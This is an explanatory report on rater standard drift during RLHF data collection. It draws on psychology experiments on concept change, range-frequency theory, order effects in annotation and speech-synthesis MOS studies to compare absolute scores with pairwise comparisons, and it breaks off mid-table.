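# How human raters' standards shift as a model improves, and how to keep their ratings usable for training

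## Why the same answer can receive a different rating later

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Chatbot developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, such as a request for a wedding toast, but most people can pick the better of two toasts. The people who make these judgments are usually contractors or crowdworkers. They are also called annotators or labelers, but this report calls them all raters.

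A large project collects judgments over weeks or months while the model improves, and the raters may change too. Someone who has spent two months reading steadily better toasts may expect more of a toast than on the first day, so the same answer that got a 5 out of 7 at the start gets a 4 later. This is a problem for developers who use the scores to track progress, because the averages can look the same whether raters have become stricter or the model has stopped improving.

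### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step procedure that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts, as a single number, how good people would find an answer to a given prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher numbers, with a penalty for straying far from its behavior at the start of this step. This last step used some 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the language model trained on whatever the reward model had learned from the raters, including any errors.

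The second and third steps can repeat. Raters judge answers from the improved model, a new reward model learns from those judgments, and the language model trains against the new reward model. A collection round is one batch of human judgments on the current model's outputs, followed by further training.

Developers collect ratings repeatedly because a reward model is only as good as the range of answers it has learned from. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, traces the problem to the first round, when the initial model's answers are mostly poor, so a reward model trained on them becomes unreliable at judging the better answers that come later. Lambert, in his introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the usual remedy is to collect judgments on answers from the current family of models. He writes that a typical contract for this data runs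 for six weeks, with the vendor delivering a batch each week.

Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from early versions of the model, but later teams updated the model repeatedly as they collected comparisons. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated the models shown to raters roughly weekly for about five weeks. Meta's researchers, in *Llama 2* (2023), trained five successive RLHF versions as new batches came in, and sampled answers from both the old and the new model in the following round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, documents in unusual detail the development of a social chat model through 15 versions.

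Human preferences are no longer the only training signal. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference judgments and rubrics (written lists of criteria) as the two dominant kinds of supervision in fields where no program can check the answer. Lambert notes that it is not public how much of the newest models' preference data comes from people.

### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula

A developer can ask a rater for two kinds of judgment. An absolute score is a rating of one answer on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The two are easy to confuse because raters often record comparisons as numbers too. On one common five-point form, 1 means that A is much better, 3 means a tie and 5 means that B is much better. These numbers measure only how the two answers compare, so both answers could be bad whichever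 number the rater picks.

Most developers train on comparisons and use scores for checking. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Separately, they had raters score overall quality from 1 to 7 to evaluate the models. The Llama 2 team also trained its reward models on pairs. To check the reward model, the team had three annotators score answers on a 7-point scale, and their scores generally agreed with the model's.

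To get from "A beat B" to a number for each answer, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a reward, r. Then

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that raters choose A. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises this to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is −log of the probability given to the winner. With a gap of 1 in A's favor, the penalty is 0.31 if raters chose A and 1.31, about four times as large, if they chose B.

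The formula describes raters reasonably well. Bai and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the gap in reward and counted how often people had picked the higher-scoring answer. For a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the counts followed the formula's curve closely. The fit was slightly worse for a reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 4 and 3 give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 104 and 103. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, so somebody has to choose it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written examples averaged 0.

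The formula also gives each answer the same reward in March as in May. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call this the stable target assumption, meaning that people prefer A to B with one fixed probability, which can be estimated from enough noisy labels. Averaging removes random variation around that value, but if many raters lean the same way for a long time, averaging doesn't remove the bias and the reward model learns it. Their paper is about raters under stress and offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the assumption to control engineering, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. They argue that human preferences drift with experience.

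### What changes between rounds besides the model

One reason ratings shift is that the prompts change. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's team made prompts more complex as the model improved, to target the areas where it still lagged. This is sensible for training, but a better model can then receive a lower average score because its prompts are harder.

The pool of raters also changes. Bai and colleagues warn that their crowdworkers were "not held fixed" and that their quality probably rose during the project, which makes it harder to tell whether weekly updating helped. Ouyang and colleagues roughly estimated the effect of changing raters. They split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the held-out group, compared with 72.4% on the groups used for training. The drop is small, but all of these raters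 had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions.

Raters' instructions can change over the course of a project. During training, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful rater should score some answers differently under the two sets of instructions, even if the rater's own standard hasn't changed. At Meta, Nie and colleagues revised their questions as new features and new failures appeared. When version 12 of the model began to overuse emojis, they adjusted the guidelines for the next versions.

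The same answer can also get a different rating because the rater's standard has changed. A rating standard is how good an answer must be for a given rater to give it a certain rating, and a change in that standard over time is called standard drift. Severity is how harshly a rater scores compared with other raters, or with the same rater at another time. A rater whose standard rises has become more severe.

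There is little direct evidence that raters' standards drift during language-model training. Bai and colleagues report a possible case. They scored models by how often raters preferred one to another, and their simplest models scored closer together than comparable models had in an earlier study. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text. They add that raters' expectations may have shifted, because the raters had mostly been talking to better models before this test. They offer this alongside two other explanations and did not test it. Most controlled experiments on shifting standards come from psychology.

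Raters can also change their minds without any drift in their standards, because people are quite inconsistent from one day to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where the first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. These reversals go in both directions and mostly cancel out in an average, whereas drift goes in one direction and stays in the average however many ratings a team collects.

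### Three rounds on a 7-point scale

An invented example shows how drift hides in ordinary results. Raters score answers from 1 to 7 in three rounds. Take "true quality" to mean the score an answer would get from the raters as they were in round 1. The model improves, and its true mean quality is 4.0, then 4.8, then 5.4. Meanwhile the raters grow stricter: compared with round 1, their standard has risen by 0.5 in round 2 and by 1.0 in round 3. Suppose that

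rating = quality − shift in standard

The team collecting the ratings then sees means of 4.0, 4.3 and 4.4 in the three rounds. The model's quality has risen by 1.4 points, but its mean rating has risen by only 0.4. Between the second and third rounds, quality rose by 0.6 and the mean rating by 0.1, which most teams would call a plateau. If raters scored the same answer of quality 4.0 in every round, they would give it 4.0, 3.5 and then 3.0.

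The difficulty is that other histories produce exactly the same observed means.

| What happened | True mean quality | Rise in standard | Observed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model keeps improving, raters get stricter | 4.0, 4.8, 5.4 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 |
| Model slows down, raters stay the same | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 |
| Model does not improve, raters get more lenient | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 0, −0.3, −0.4 | 4.0, 4.3, 4.4 |

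The team has only the three means in the right-hand column, but it wants to know five numbers: the quality in each of three rounds and the shift in the last two (the first is zero by definition). Any choice of shifts, added to the observed means, gives a set of possible true qualities that fits the data perfectly.

More ratings do not separate a change in the model's quality from a change in the raters' standards. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, then 10,000 ratings per round give each mean a standard error of about 0.01. The team would know precisely that the third round's mean was 4.4, but not whether the model's quality was 4.4 or 5.4.

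The right decision also differs among the three histories. A team whose model is really improving more slowly might look for new data or a different training method. A team whose raters have become stricter might throw away a method that was working.

In real collections, the prompts, raters and instructions all change at once. Nie and colleagues tested their reward models on later batches of comparisons that the models had not trained on. One trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with raters on 72.5% of pairs in its own latest batch, where raters had judged finished conversations. On the next three batches it agreed on 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The raters' standards may have changed, but each batch also came from newer models and fresh user traffic. A reward model trained on all four batches still scored 74.2% on the earliest, which is some evidence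 that the batches do not outright conflict. Nie and colleagues credit this to keeping their guidelines largely constant. That is plausible, though a uniform rise in raters' standards would not change which answer they chose in each pair, so it would not show up in these figures.

The team in the example did not include the same answers in every round. If it had, any change in those answers' ratings would have come from the raters. An unchanged answer, or pair of answers, that a team deliberately repeats this way is called an anchor item. Anchor items are unrelated to anchoring bias, which is psychologists' term for the pull of a value or item seen earlier on a later judgment. For example, a rater who has just seen the number 6 may drift toward 6 on the next answer. Raters can show anchoring bias even in a collection that contains no anchor items.

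The formula in the example is a simplification because it subtracts the same amount from every answer, for every rater. In practice, some raters will get stricter faster than others. On a 7-point scale, an answer of quality 1.5 cannot lose a full point, because the lowest rating is 1. Raters may also become stricter about one property but not another. For example, raters who have got used to fluent prose may stop giving credit for it but care about factual errors as much as before.

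It is still a reasonable first guess that a rater's standard shifts by the same amount for every item. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in papers on natural language processing, includes a check on two annotators who labeled items as annoying or not. One of them labeled 5.6% of recent items annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so the annotator's standard seems to have shifted between the two. According to the study, because the items came in random order, such a shift would affect every group of items alike and distort comparisons between groups less than the raw rates. Of the same annotator's 80 hidden repeats, two changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is only weak evidence of a shift because so few changes could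 be due to chance.

How a stricter standard affects comparisons depends on whether it lowers the reward of both answers equally. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let an answer's reward depend on the rater's state, and put that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. If a stricter state takes the same amount c off both answers, c cancels, because (r_A − c) − (r_B − c) = r_A − r_B, and the rater picks A as often as before. If it takes 1.0 off a long-winded answer and 0.2 off a terse one, the long-winded answer loses 0.8 relative to the terse one. If it used to win 73% of the time, it would now win about 55%.

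## How raters' standards move with what they have been shown

People judge most things partly by comparing them with similar things they have seen recently. A mild day feels warm in February and cool in July. Someone rating a chatbot compares its answers with the ones it gave recently, which get better every round.

The best evidence on how raters' standards shift with what they have already seen comes from laboratory experiments with colored dots, faces and short texts, and from crowdsourced ratings of translations. None of these studies followed a language model's raters through training, so applying the results to them is an inference.

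### When clear cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, ran seven experiments and found that when clear cases of a category became rare, people started to count borderline cases as members. For a chatbot rater, the category might be "unacceptable answer". In the first round, perhaps a third of the answers are plainly unacceptable, and the rater passes a clumsy but correct one. By the fifth round, hardly any are, and the rater starts to fail clumsy but correct answers.

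Twenty-one Harvard students in Study 1 watched 1,000 dots appear one at a time, each for half a second, and pressed a key to record whether each one was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and the experimenters split this range into a purple half and a blue half. For a control group, 50% of the dots came from the blue half throughout. For the other students, that share was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 40%, 28% and 16%, and stayed at 6% from trial 351 to the end.

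Levari and colleagues then compared how the students had judged each shade in the first 200 trials and in the last 200. The control group's judgments did not change, but the students who had seen blue dots become rare called more of the in-between shades blue by the end. Each shade stayed the same color throughout, so the shift was in how the students judged it.

The experimenters ran four more studies with the same dots to see what might stop the shift. In Study 2, with 39 students, they told the group facing the change that blue dots would become less common, but that group's concept of blue still expanded.

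Study 3, with 91 students, tested the remedies that a project manager would probably try first. The experimenters told some students to do their best to answer the same way if they saw a dot again. They gave others the same instruction and promised a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. Both groups still shifted. The study's statistical model estimated how much further each group moved than the control group, in units that are useful mainly for comparing the groups. The estimate was 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those told to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who could also win the bonus. So the bonus group shifted about 30% less than students with no instruction, and the group with only the instruction shifted about 27% more. The groups were small, and it's hard to see why asking for consistency would do harm, so the 27% increase is less certain than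 the finding that asking didn't help. The bonus was also small and uncertain, and better pay for consistency might do more.

Study 4 (37 students) compared the gradual decline with a sudden drop from 50% to 6% at trial 201. The shifts did not differ significantly in size. If raters behave the same way, a team can't avoid the problem by releasing improved models to them in small steps.

Study 5 (22 students) reversed the change, raising the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%. The students became less likely to call an in-between shade blue. A better model makes bad answers rare and excellent answers common. If the effect carries over to raters, they will count more borderline answers as bad and fewer as excellent, and both changes make their ratings stricter.

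The last two studies moved away from color. In Study 6, 48 students made 800 judgments of whether a computer-generated face was a threat. When threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, the students began to call more of the neutral faces threatening.

Study 7 is the closest to rating text. In it, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which averaged about 25 words and stayed on the screen until the student decided. The experimenters had sorted the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical, using average scores from several hundred online raters on a scale of 1 to 7. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reaction. For one group of students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. This group rejected more of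 the ambiguous proposals in the last 48 trials than in the first 48, and the control group did not.

### Feedback turns the shift around

Airport screeners and radiologists have the opposite problem. They miss more weapons and tumors when these are rare, because they become less willing to call a doubtful case a target. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that the difference came from whether people find out if their judgments were right.

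Experiment 1 used the judgments of 51 people recruited online, who each judged two series of 600 dots. In one series, the computer told them after every dot whether they had been correct, counting any dot from the blue half of the range as blue. The other series gave no feedback. Blue dots made up 50% of the first 200 trials and 10% of the remaining 400, and nobody told the participants about the change. Once blue dots became rare, people called more of the borderline dots blue without feedback, as in the earlier study, and fewer with feedback.

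Two measures from signal detection theory separate the ability to tell things apart from the readiness to say yes. A hit is a "blue" response to a dot from the blue half, and a false alarm is a "blue" response to a dot from the purple half. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the person says yes more readily.

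A rater might at first flag 84% of unacceptable answers and wrongly flag 16% of acceptable ones, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. Two months later she flags 93% and 31%. The z values are now 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is still 2, but c has fallen to −0.5. She can tell good answers from bad ones as well as before, but her standard is stricter. A manager who looked only at the 93% would think she had become more careful.

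Lyu and colleagues found this pattern in people's judgments of the dots, where d′ barely changed while c rose with feedback and fell without it. In a later experiment with shapes, d′ dropped a little in some conditions, from about 2.5 or 2.6 to 2.3. A quality check that tests only whether a rater can still tell strong answers from weak ones would therefore probably miss this kind of drift.

They attribute the reversal to the fact that, without feedback, people can track only their own responses. Someone who has been pressing "blue" for half the dots and now presses it for a tenth may suspect that she has become too strict about what counts as blue, and correct for it by pressing "blue" more often.

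With feedback, a person can also track her errors. Suppose she misjudges one dot in ten, whichever color it is. When half of 100 dots are blue, she misses 5 blue dots and wrongly calls 5 purple dots blue. When only 10 are blue, she misses 1 and wrongly calls 9 purple dots blue. Nine of her ten mistakes now come from saying "blue" when the dot is purple, so she says "blue" less often. The experiments did not measure what people were monitoring, so this is a hypothesis that fits the results.

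A chatbot rater who used to reject a third of the answers and now rejects one in twenty may wonder whether she has stopped paying attention.

Experiment 2 repeated the design with 48 people and a made-up category. After reading a definition and looking at examples, they judged whether shapes were "Boubas" (rounded). Their judgments reversed with feedback in the same way, provided they did the series without feedback first. People who did the series with feedback first kept the cautious standard they had learned, and their category did not expand in the series without feedback. So the definition and examples did not prevent the shift, but earlier feedback did.

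Lyu and colleagues suggest that hospitals might mix a few cases with known answers into a radiologist's workload and give feedback on those. They add that nobody knows how partial or delayed feedback would work. Results also vary by task. In one study they cite, fingerprint examiners became more cautious with feedback and did not shift without it.

Most preference raters don't get this kind of feedback, because a rating of something like a wedding toast can't be proven right or wrong. Where judgments can be checked, as with factual errors, a team could correct raters after each one, but the laboratory results suggest that this might make raters too lenient once errors become rare.

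### Scoring by range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula in the 1960s that predicts such shifts. In his range-frequency theory, a person judges an item by where it falls between the worst and best items in view, and by how many of the others it beats:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 for the bottom of the scale to 1 for the top. R is the item's position in the range, which is its distance from the worst item divided by the distance from worst to best. F is the item's rank counted from the bottom, minus 1, divided by the number of items minus 1. The weight w sets how much the range counts compared with the rank, and they count equally when w is 0.5. On a 7-point scale the score is 1 + 6J.

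Imagine one answer of quality 5 that a rater meets in four different batches, with w = 0.5.

| Quality of the answers in the batch | R | F | J | Score for the answer of quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 4, 5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.75 |
| 2, 5, 5.5, 5.8, 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 1, 5, 6, 6.5, 7 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 3.75 |

The first two rows are an early and a late round of training. The same answer gets half the score in the late round that it got in the early one. The choice of w hardly matters here, since the late score would be 3.0 on range alone and 2.5 on rank alone. The averages are more worrying, because mean quality rises from 4.0 in the early batch to 5.7 in the late one, but the mean score that the formula predicts rises only from 4.0 to 4.2. This is the same kind of false plateau as in the three-round example.

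The third row has the same best and worst answers as the first, so R is unchanged, but it has more good answers and fewer weak ones. The rating of the quality-5 answer still drops by 1.5 points. This matches the dot experiments, where very blue dots became less common but never disappeared.

In the fourth row, a terrible answer of quality 1 replaces the worst answer in the late batch, and the score of the quality-5 answer recovers from 2.75 to 3.75. Levari tested a version of this idea in 2022 and, according to Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), found that adding more extreme examples of the rarer category reduced or eliminated the shift. So it is at least plausible that keeping some old, weak answers in each batch would steady raters' scores.

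Some direct evidence supports the formula as an account of concept change. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the shift with colors. Both Parducci's formula and a rival model could predict the shift's size and timing. In a further task, people rated how similar the colors were without sorting them into categories, and these ratings also changed when 90% of the colors came from one category. The effect may therefore change how people see the items, as well as how they label them.

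The formula is probably too extreme for real raters. It has no term for written instructions, and people who have memorized a description of a 5 may be less influenced by the rest of the batch. But listening tests of synthetic speech show the same kind of drop, with old systems scoring lower once better ones are added.

### How general the effect is

Albrecht and Spektor doubt that concept change is universal. They tested a tiny long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older kind of neural network that processes items in sequence, and did not test people or language models. They trained the network to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into low and high. In the training run closest to the human experiments, the first 500 numbers were evenly spread, and 90% of the next 500 were low.

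The network moved in the opposite direction from people. On a test where high numbers were rare, it recognized essentially all of the low numbers but only 61% of the high ones, so it was putting doubtful cases in the common category. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect. But the network was trained with the correct label for every number, which resembles the feedback in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where people who got feedback also leaned toward the common category. The result is therefore hard to interpret, and it is little evidence of how a large language model would behave as a judge.

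Albrecht and Spektor base their doubts about people on research by Devine and colleagues on judgments of body size. Young women's judgments shifted when thin bodies became more or less common, and young men's did not. Albrecht and Spektor take this as a sign that social expectations decide where the effect appears. But the same study of men did find a shift when muscular bodies became more or less common. People's standards may move mainly on qualities they already care about. If so, a chatbot rater who cares a lot about tone and little about formatting might become stricter about tone alone.

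### From one answer to the next

Some psychologists explain concept change as the sum of many small effects of each item on the next. Researchers who use crowdworkers to label text have measured such effects directly and found them in both directions.

A contrast effect makes an item look worse after a good one and better after a bad one. Assimilation, a form of anchoring bias, pulls a judgment toward the previous one. The gambler's fallacy can look like contrast. A worker who expects about half the answers to be "true" and has just pressed "true" four times may feel that a "false" is due.

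Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for these effects with a simple regression:

label = b₀ + b₁ × (same worker's previous label) + b₂ × (true value) + noise

If workers judge each item on its own merits, b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ means assimilation, and a negative one means either contrast or the gambler's fallacy, though the regression doesn't show which.

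They found negative values of b₁ in two sets of two-choice judgments, one on whether one sentence followed from another and one on which of two events came first. Among reasonably accurate workers, b₁ was −0.17 for sentences and −0.57 for events. A worker who would answer "true" half of the time after a "false" would therefore answer "true" after a "true" about 46% of the time in the sentence task and about 36% of the time in the event task.

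Workers who scored translations on a 100-point scale showed assimilation, meaning that their scores shifted toward the score they had just given. Among good workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next score by 0.03 standard deviations. Among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks, the increase was 0.19 standard deviations. The effect also shrank among good workers, from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence task to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the scale.

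Mathur and colleagues also found that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they came right after a high-scored translation than when they came right after a low-scored one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all the workers saw the translations in the same order and so had the same bias.

The 0.18 gap may be an overestimate because it compares raw scores, and some translations that followed good ones may have been better themselves. The regression controls for true quality, and its coefficient of 0.03 implies a gap of about 0.07. The 0.07 may be an underestimate, because the regression measures true quality by averaging scores from workers who shared the bias. On a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, these gaps come to between 0.1 and 0.2 points.

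Good workers who rated the emotions in news headlines showed no reliable effect. Workers gave several other ratings between one judgment of anger, for example, and the next, which may have weakened the influence.

Order also affects judgments that resemble safety labeling. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied 3,000 tweets that annotators had labeled in batches of 50 for hate speech and offensive language. They found that the labels depended on the order in which annotators saw the tweets. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports that when judges see candidates one after another, as in contests, the most common finding is that later items rank higher. It also proposes a statistical correction.

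Mathur and colleagues recommend the cheaper fix of showing each worker the items in a different random order. An answer then follows a strong one for some workers and a weak one for others, so the effects mostly cancel when the ratings are averaged. Shuffling reduces order effects within a round but not differences between rounds, because when a later batch has better answers, workers see those better answers whatever the order.

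### Which effects would make a rater stricter

The predictions in the right-hand column are inferences. Nobody in these studies was rating a model that improved.

| Effect | Tested on | Prediction as a model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Concept change without feedback | Dots, shapes, faces, research proposals | Stricter |
| Concept change with feedback on every item | Dots, shapes | More lenient |
| Scoring by range and rank | Colors | Stricter |
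| Contrast with the previous item | Yes-or-no labels on text, where the gambler's fallacy could also explain it | Stricter |
| Assimilation to the previous item | Scores for translations | Slightly more lenient |
| Higher ranks for later items | Items judged in sequence | No change between rounds if each round is about as long and in random order |

Most of these effects would tend to make raters stricter. The main exception for raters without feedback is assimilation, and it is small. If every answer in the stream improved by one standard deviation, assimilation at the rate Mathur and colleagues measured would raise scores by about 0.03 standard deviations. The range-frequency formula predicts drops many times that size, even if real raters' scores fall only half as much as it predicts.

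Concept change could also affect comparisons if the form asks how much better the preferred answer is. As a model's answers become more alike, pairs with a large gap in quality become rare, and raters may start to call an answer "much better" when it is only modestly better. A team that gives extra weight to strong preferences would then give that weight to weaker ones in later rounds. None of the experiments tested this.

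Raters may also become stricter on purpose because they know what the model can now do, just as trainers often expect more of a learner who is improving. This policy-dependent feedback would lower scores in the same way as an unintended shift.

The biggest difference between the laboratory and a real collection is duration. The students judged dots in a single sitting, whereas raters work for weeks, with nights off in between. Albrecht and Spektor point out that it is still unclear whether these shifts last or depend on whatever the person has just seen. If the standard depends on the last few dozen answers, a new rater who joins in week five should be as strict as the experienced raters within a day or so. If it builds up over weeks, the new rater should score the same answers noticeably higher than they do.

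## Choosing between scores and side-by-side comparisons

When raters' standards are shifting, a team can partly protect its data by asking raters to choose between two answers to the same prompt instead of scoring each one. These choices depend much less than scores on how strict the rater is that day, because the rater applies the same standard to both answers. The drawback is that a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good.

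The best evidence that scores shift on real systems comes from text-to-speech research. Other researchers have collected both scores and comparisons on the same chatbot answers or translations, but none followed one model as it improved. Their work therefore shows how the two formats differ, but not how reliable either remains over months of training.

### Old voices get lower scores

Speech researchers usually measure quality with a mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners hear recordings one at a time and rate each from 1 to 5, and the MOS is the average rating. In the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running contest, teams build synthetic voices from the same data, and the organizers publish the recordings with their scores. Anyone can therefore play a ten-year-old recording to new listeners and see whether it gets the same score.

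In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) picked the best example of each older technology from the 2013 contest and had listeners rate these voices alongside four modern systems. The old voices scored a full point lower on the 1-to-5 scale than they had in 2013. They kept their order, but the difference between two of them was no longer significant. Le Maguer and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally not report a MOS as an absolute value.

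Listeners had spent the nine years since 2013 getting used to better synthetic voices, and they now also heard better voices in the same session. The same group later ran four more experiments on the 2013 material. According to ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary from the group's research center, the scores were sensitive to the presence of both better and worse systems. This suggests that the other systems in a session affect scores, whatever voices listeners are used to.

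Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured the effect of the session more systematically. They started with an existing test in which 304 listeners rated 187 systems spanning more than a decade of progress, including some recordings of real human speech. They kept the top half by score, then roughly the top half of that, and so on, down to 11 systems. A separate group of new listeners rated each subset.

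| Systems in the test | Largest fall from a system's original score | Significant differences among the top 11 systems | Correlation with the top 11's original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 (original test) | | 2 | |
| 93 | 1.05 | 11 | 0.85 |
| 46 | 1.11 | 17 | 0.71 |
| 23 | 0.89 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1.28 | 25 | 0.42 |

The system that fell by 1.28 points was the worst of the final 11. In the original test, no listener gave any of those 11 systems a 1. In the last test, where listeners heard only those 11, many gave the weakest ones a 1. Raters spread their scores over the whole scale whatever the actual range of quality, which psychologists call range-equalizing bias. Listeners who heard only good systems still gave high scores more often than low ones, so the spreading was incomplete.

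Cooper and Yamagishi chose the top systems by their original scores, so some probably scored high by luck and would have scored lower on any second test. But luck can't explain a fall of a full point, because each original score averaged 304 ratings from different people. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of that average is about 0.06.

The original test had barely ranked the best systems, so the low correlation of 0.42 does not mean that the new tests overturned a clear ranking. The original test found a significant difference in only two of the 55 pairs among these eleven systems. Both pairs kept their order in the new tests, and only systems that the original test had not separated swapped places. When a session includes terrible voices, listeners use little of the scale to distinguish good ones.

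*How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, examined how systems ranked over longer periods. Scores from past contests correlated strongly with scores from a new test that included all the systems, although the overall level of the scores had shifted.

Published scores for the same system can vary widely between studies. The 2018 paper that introduced Tacotron 2, a neural speech system, reported a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.53, but a 2020 study gave it 4.20 and a 2022 study gave it 3.01. The listeners, test sentences, training data and even the steps of the rating scale differed, and Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing the three numbers directly is "not at all valid". They take the decline only as a hint that researchers may be unintentionally narrowing the range of systems they test by dropping old ones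 and comparing new ones with each other.

Scores can also hold steady. Camp, Kenter and colleagues at Google repeated listening tests from the previous year with the same questions and recordings (*MOS vs. AB*, 2023). The average score changed by 0.015 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Listeners heard only one system at a time, so no better voice made it sound worse by comparison. A team training a chatbot can't copy this setup for its weekly ratings, because the answers are supposed to improve every week.

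Scores also tend to bunch at the top of the scale as systems improve, which hides differences between the best ones, according to *Position* (2025), a paper calling for more responsible evaluation of synthetic speech. Lechler and Balić (2025), in *MUSHRA-1S*, found this with speech codecs, which compress audio. In one of their experiments, ratings from 1 to 5 could not separate any two neighboring codecs among four good ones. Listeners who rated each codec against a fixed poor recording and a clean original picked up finer differences.

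### When a shift in standard cancels

When raters become uniformly stricter, their side-by-side preferences don't change, because both answers lose the same amount. The difference between two scores from the same round doesn't change either, but the difference between scores from different rounds does.

Let q be an answer's quality by the standards of round 1, and let c be how much stricter raters have become by round 3, so that the same answer scores q in round 1 and q − c in round 3. If raters score answer A in round 1 and answer B in round 3, the difference between the scores is q_A − (q_B − c), or q_A − q_B + c, which includes the change in standards. In the invented example of three rounds, raters were one point stricter by round 3. An answer of quality 4.0 scored in round 1 gets a 4.0, while an answer of quality 4.8 scored in round 3 gets only a 3.8, so the better answer has the lower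 score. If a rater in round 3 saw both answers together, they would seem to her like a 3.0 and a 3.8, which are still 0.8 apart. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would pick the better one 69% of the time, as she would have in round 1.

Side-by-side comparisons protect against shifting standards because the same person judges both answers at about the same time. Two scores given in one sitting offer the same protection, provided the team uses only the difference between them.

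A rater's choice between two answers also stays the same when scores shift by different amounts, as long as a better answer never scores lower than a worse one. For example, raters may squeeze the top of the scale together, or stretch it, as the listeners did when only good voices were left. Parducci's range-frequency formula meets this condition, because an answer's position in the range and its rank both rise with its quality. The speech results fit this fairly well, since scores moved by a point while clear differences in order mostly remained.

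### What does not cancel

This reasoning treats quality as a single number that every rater agrees on and that stays fixed. But one answer can be better than another in some ways and worse in others, and raters can change how much weight they give each difference.

Suppose raters judge answers on accuracy and style, each from 1 to 7. Answer A is accurate but clumsy, and answer B is beautifully written but has mistakes.

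| | Accuracy | Style | Overall at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Overall at weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Answer B | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

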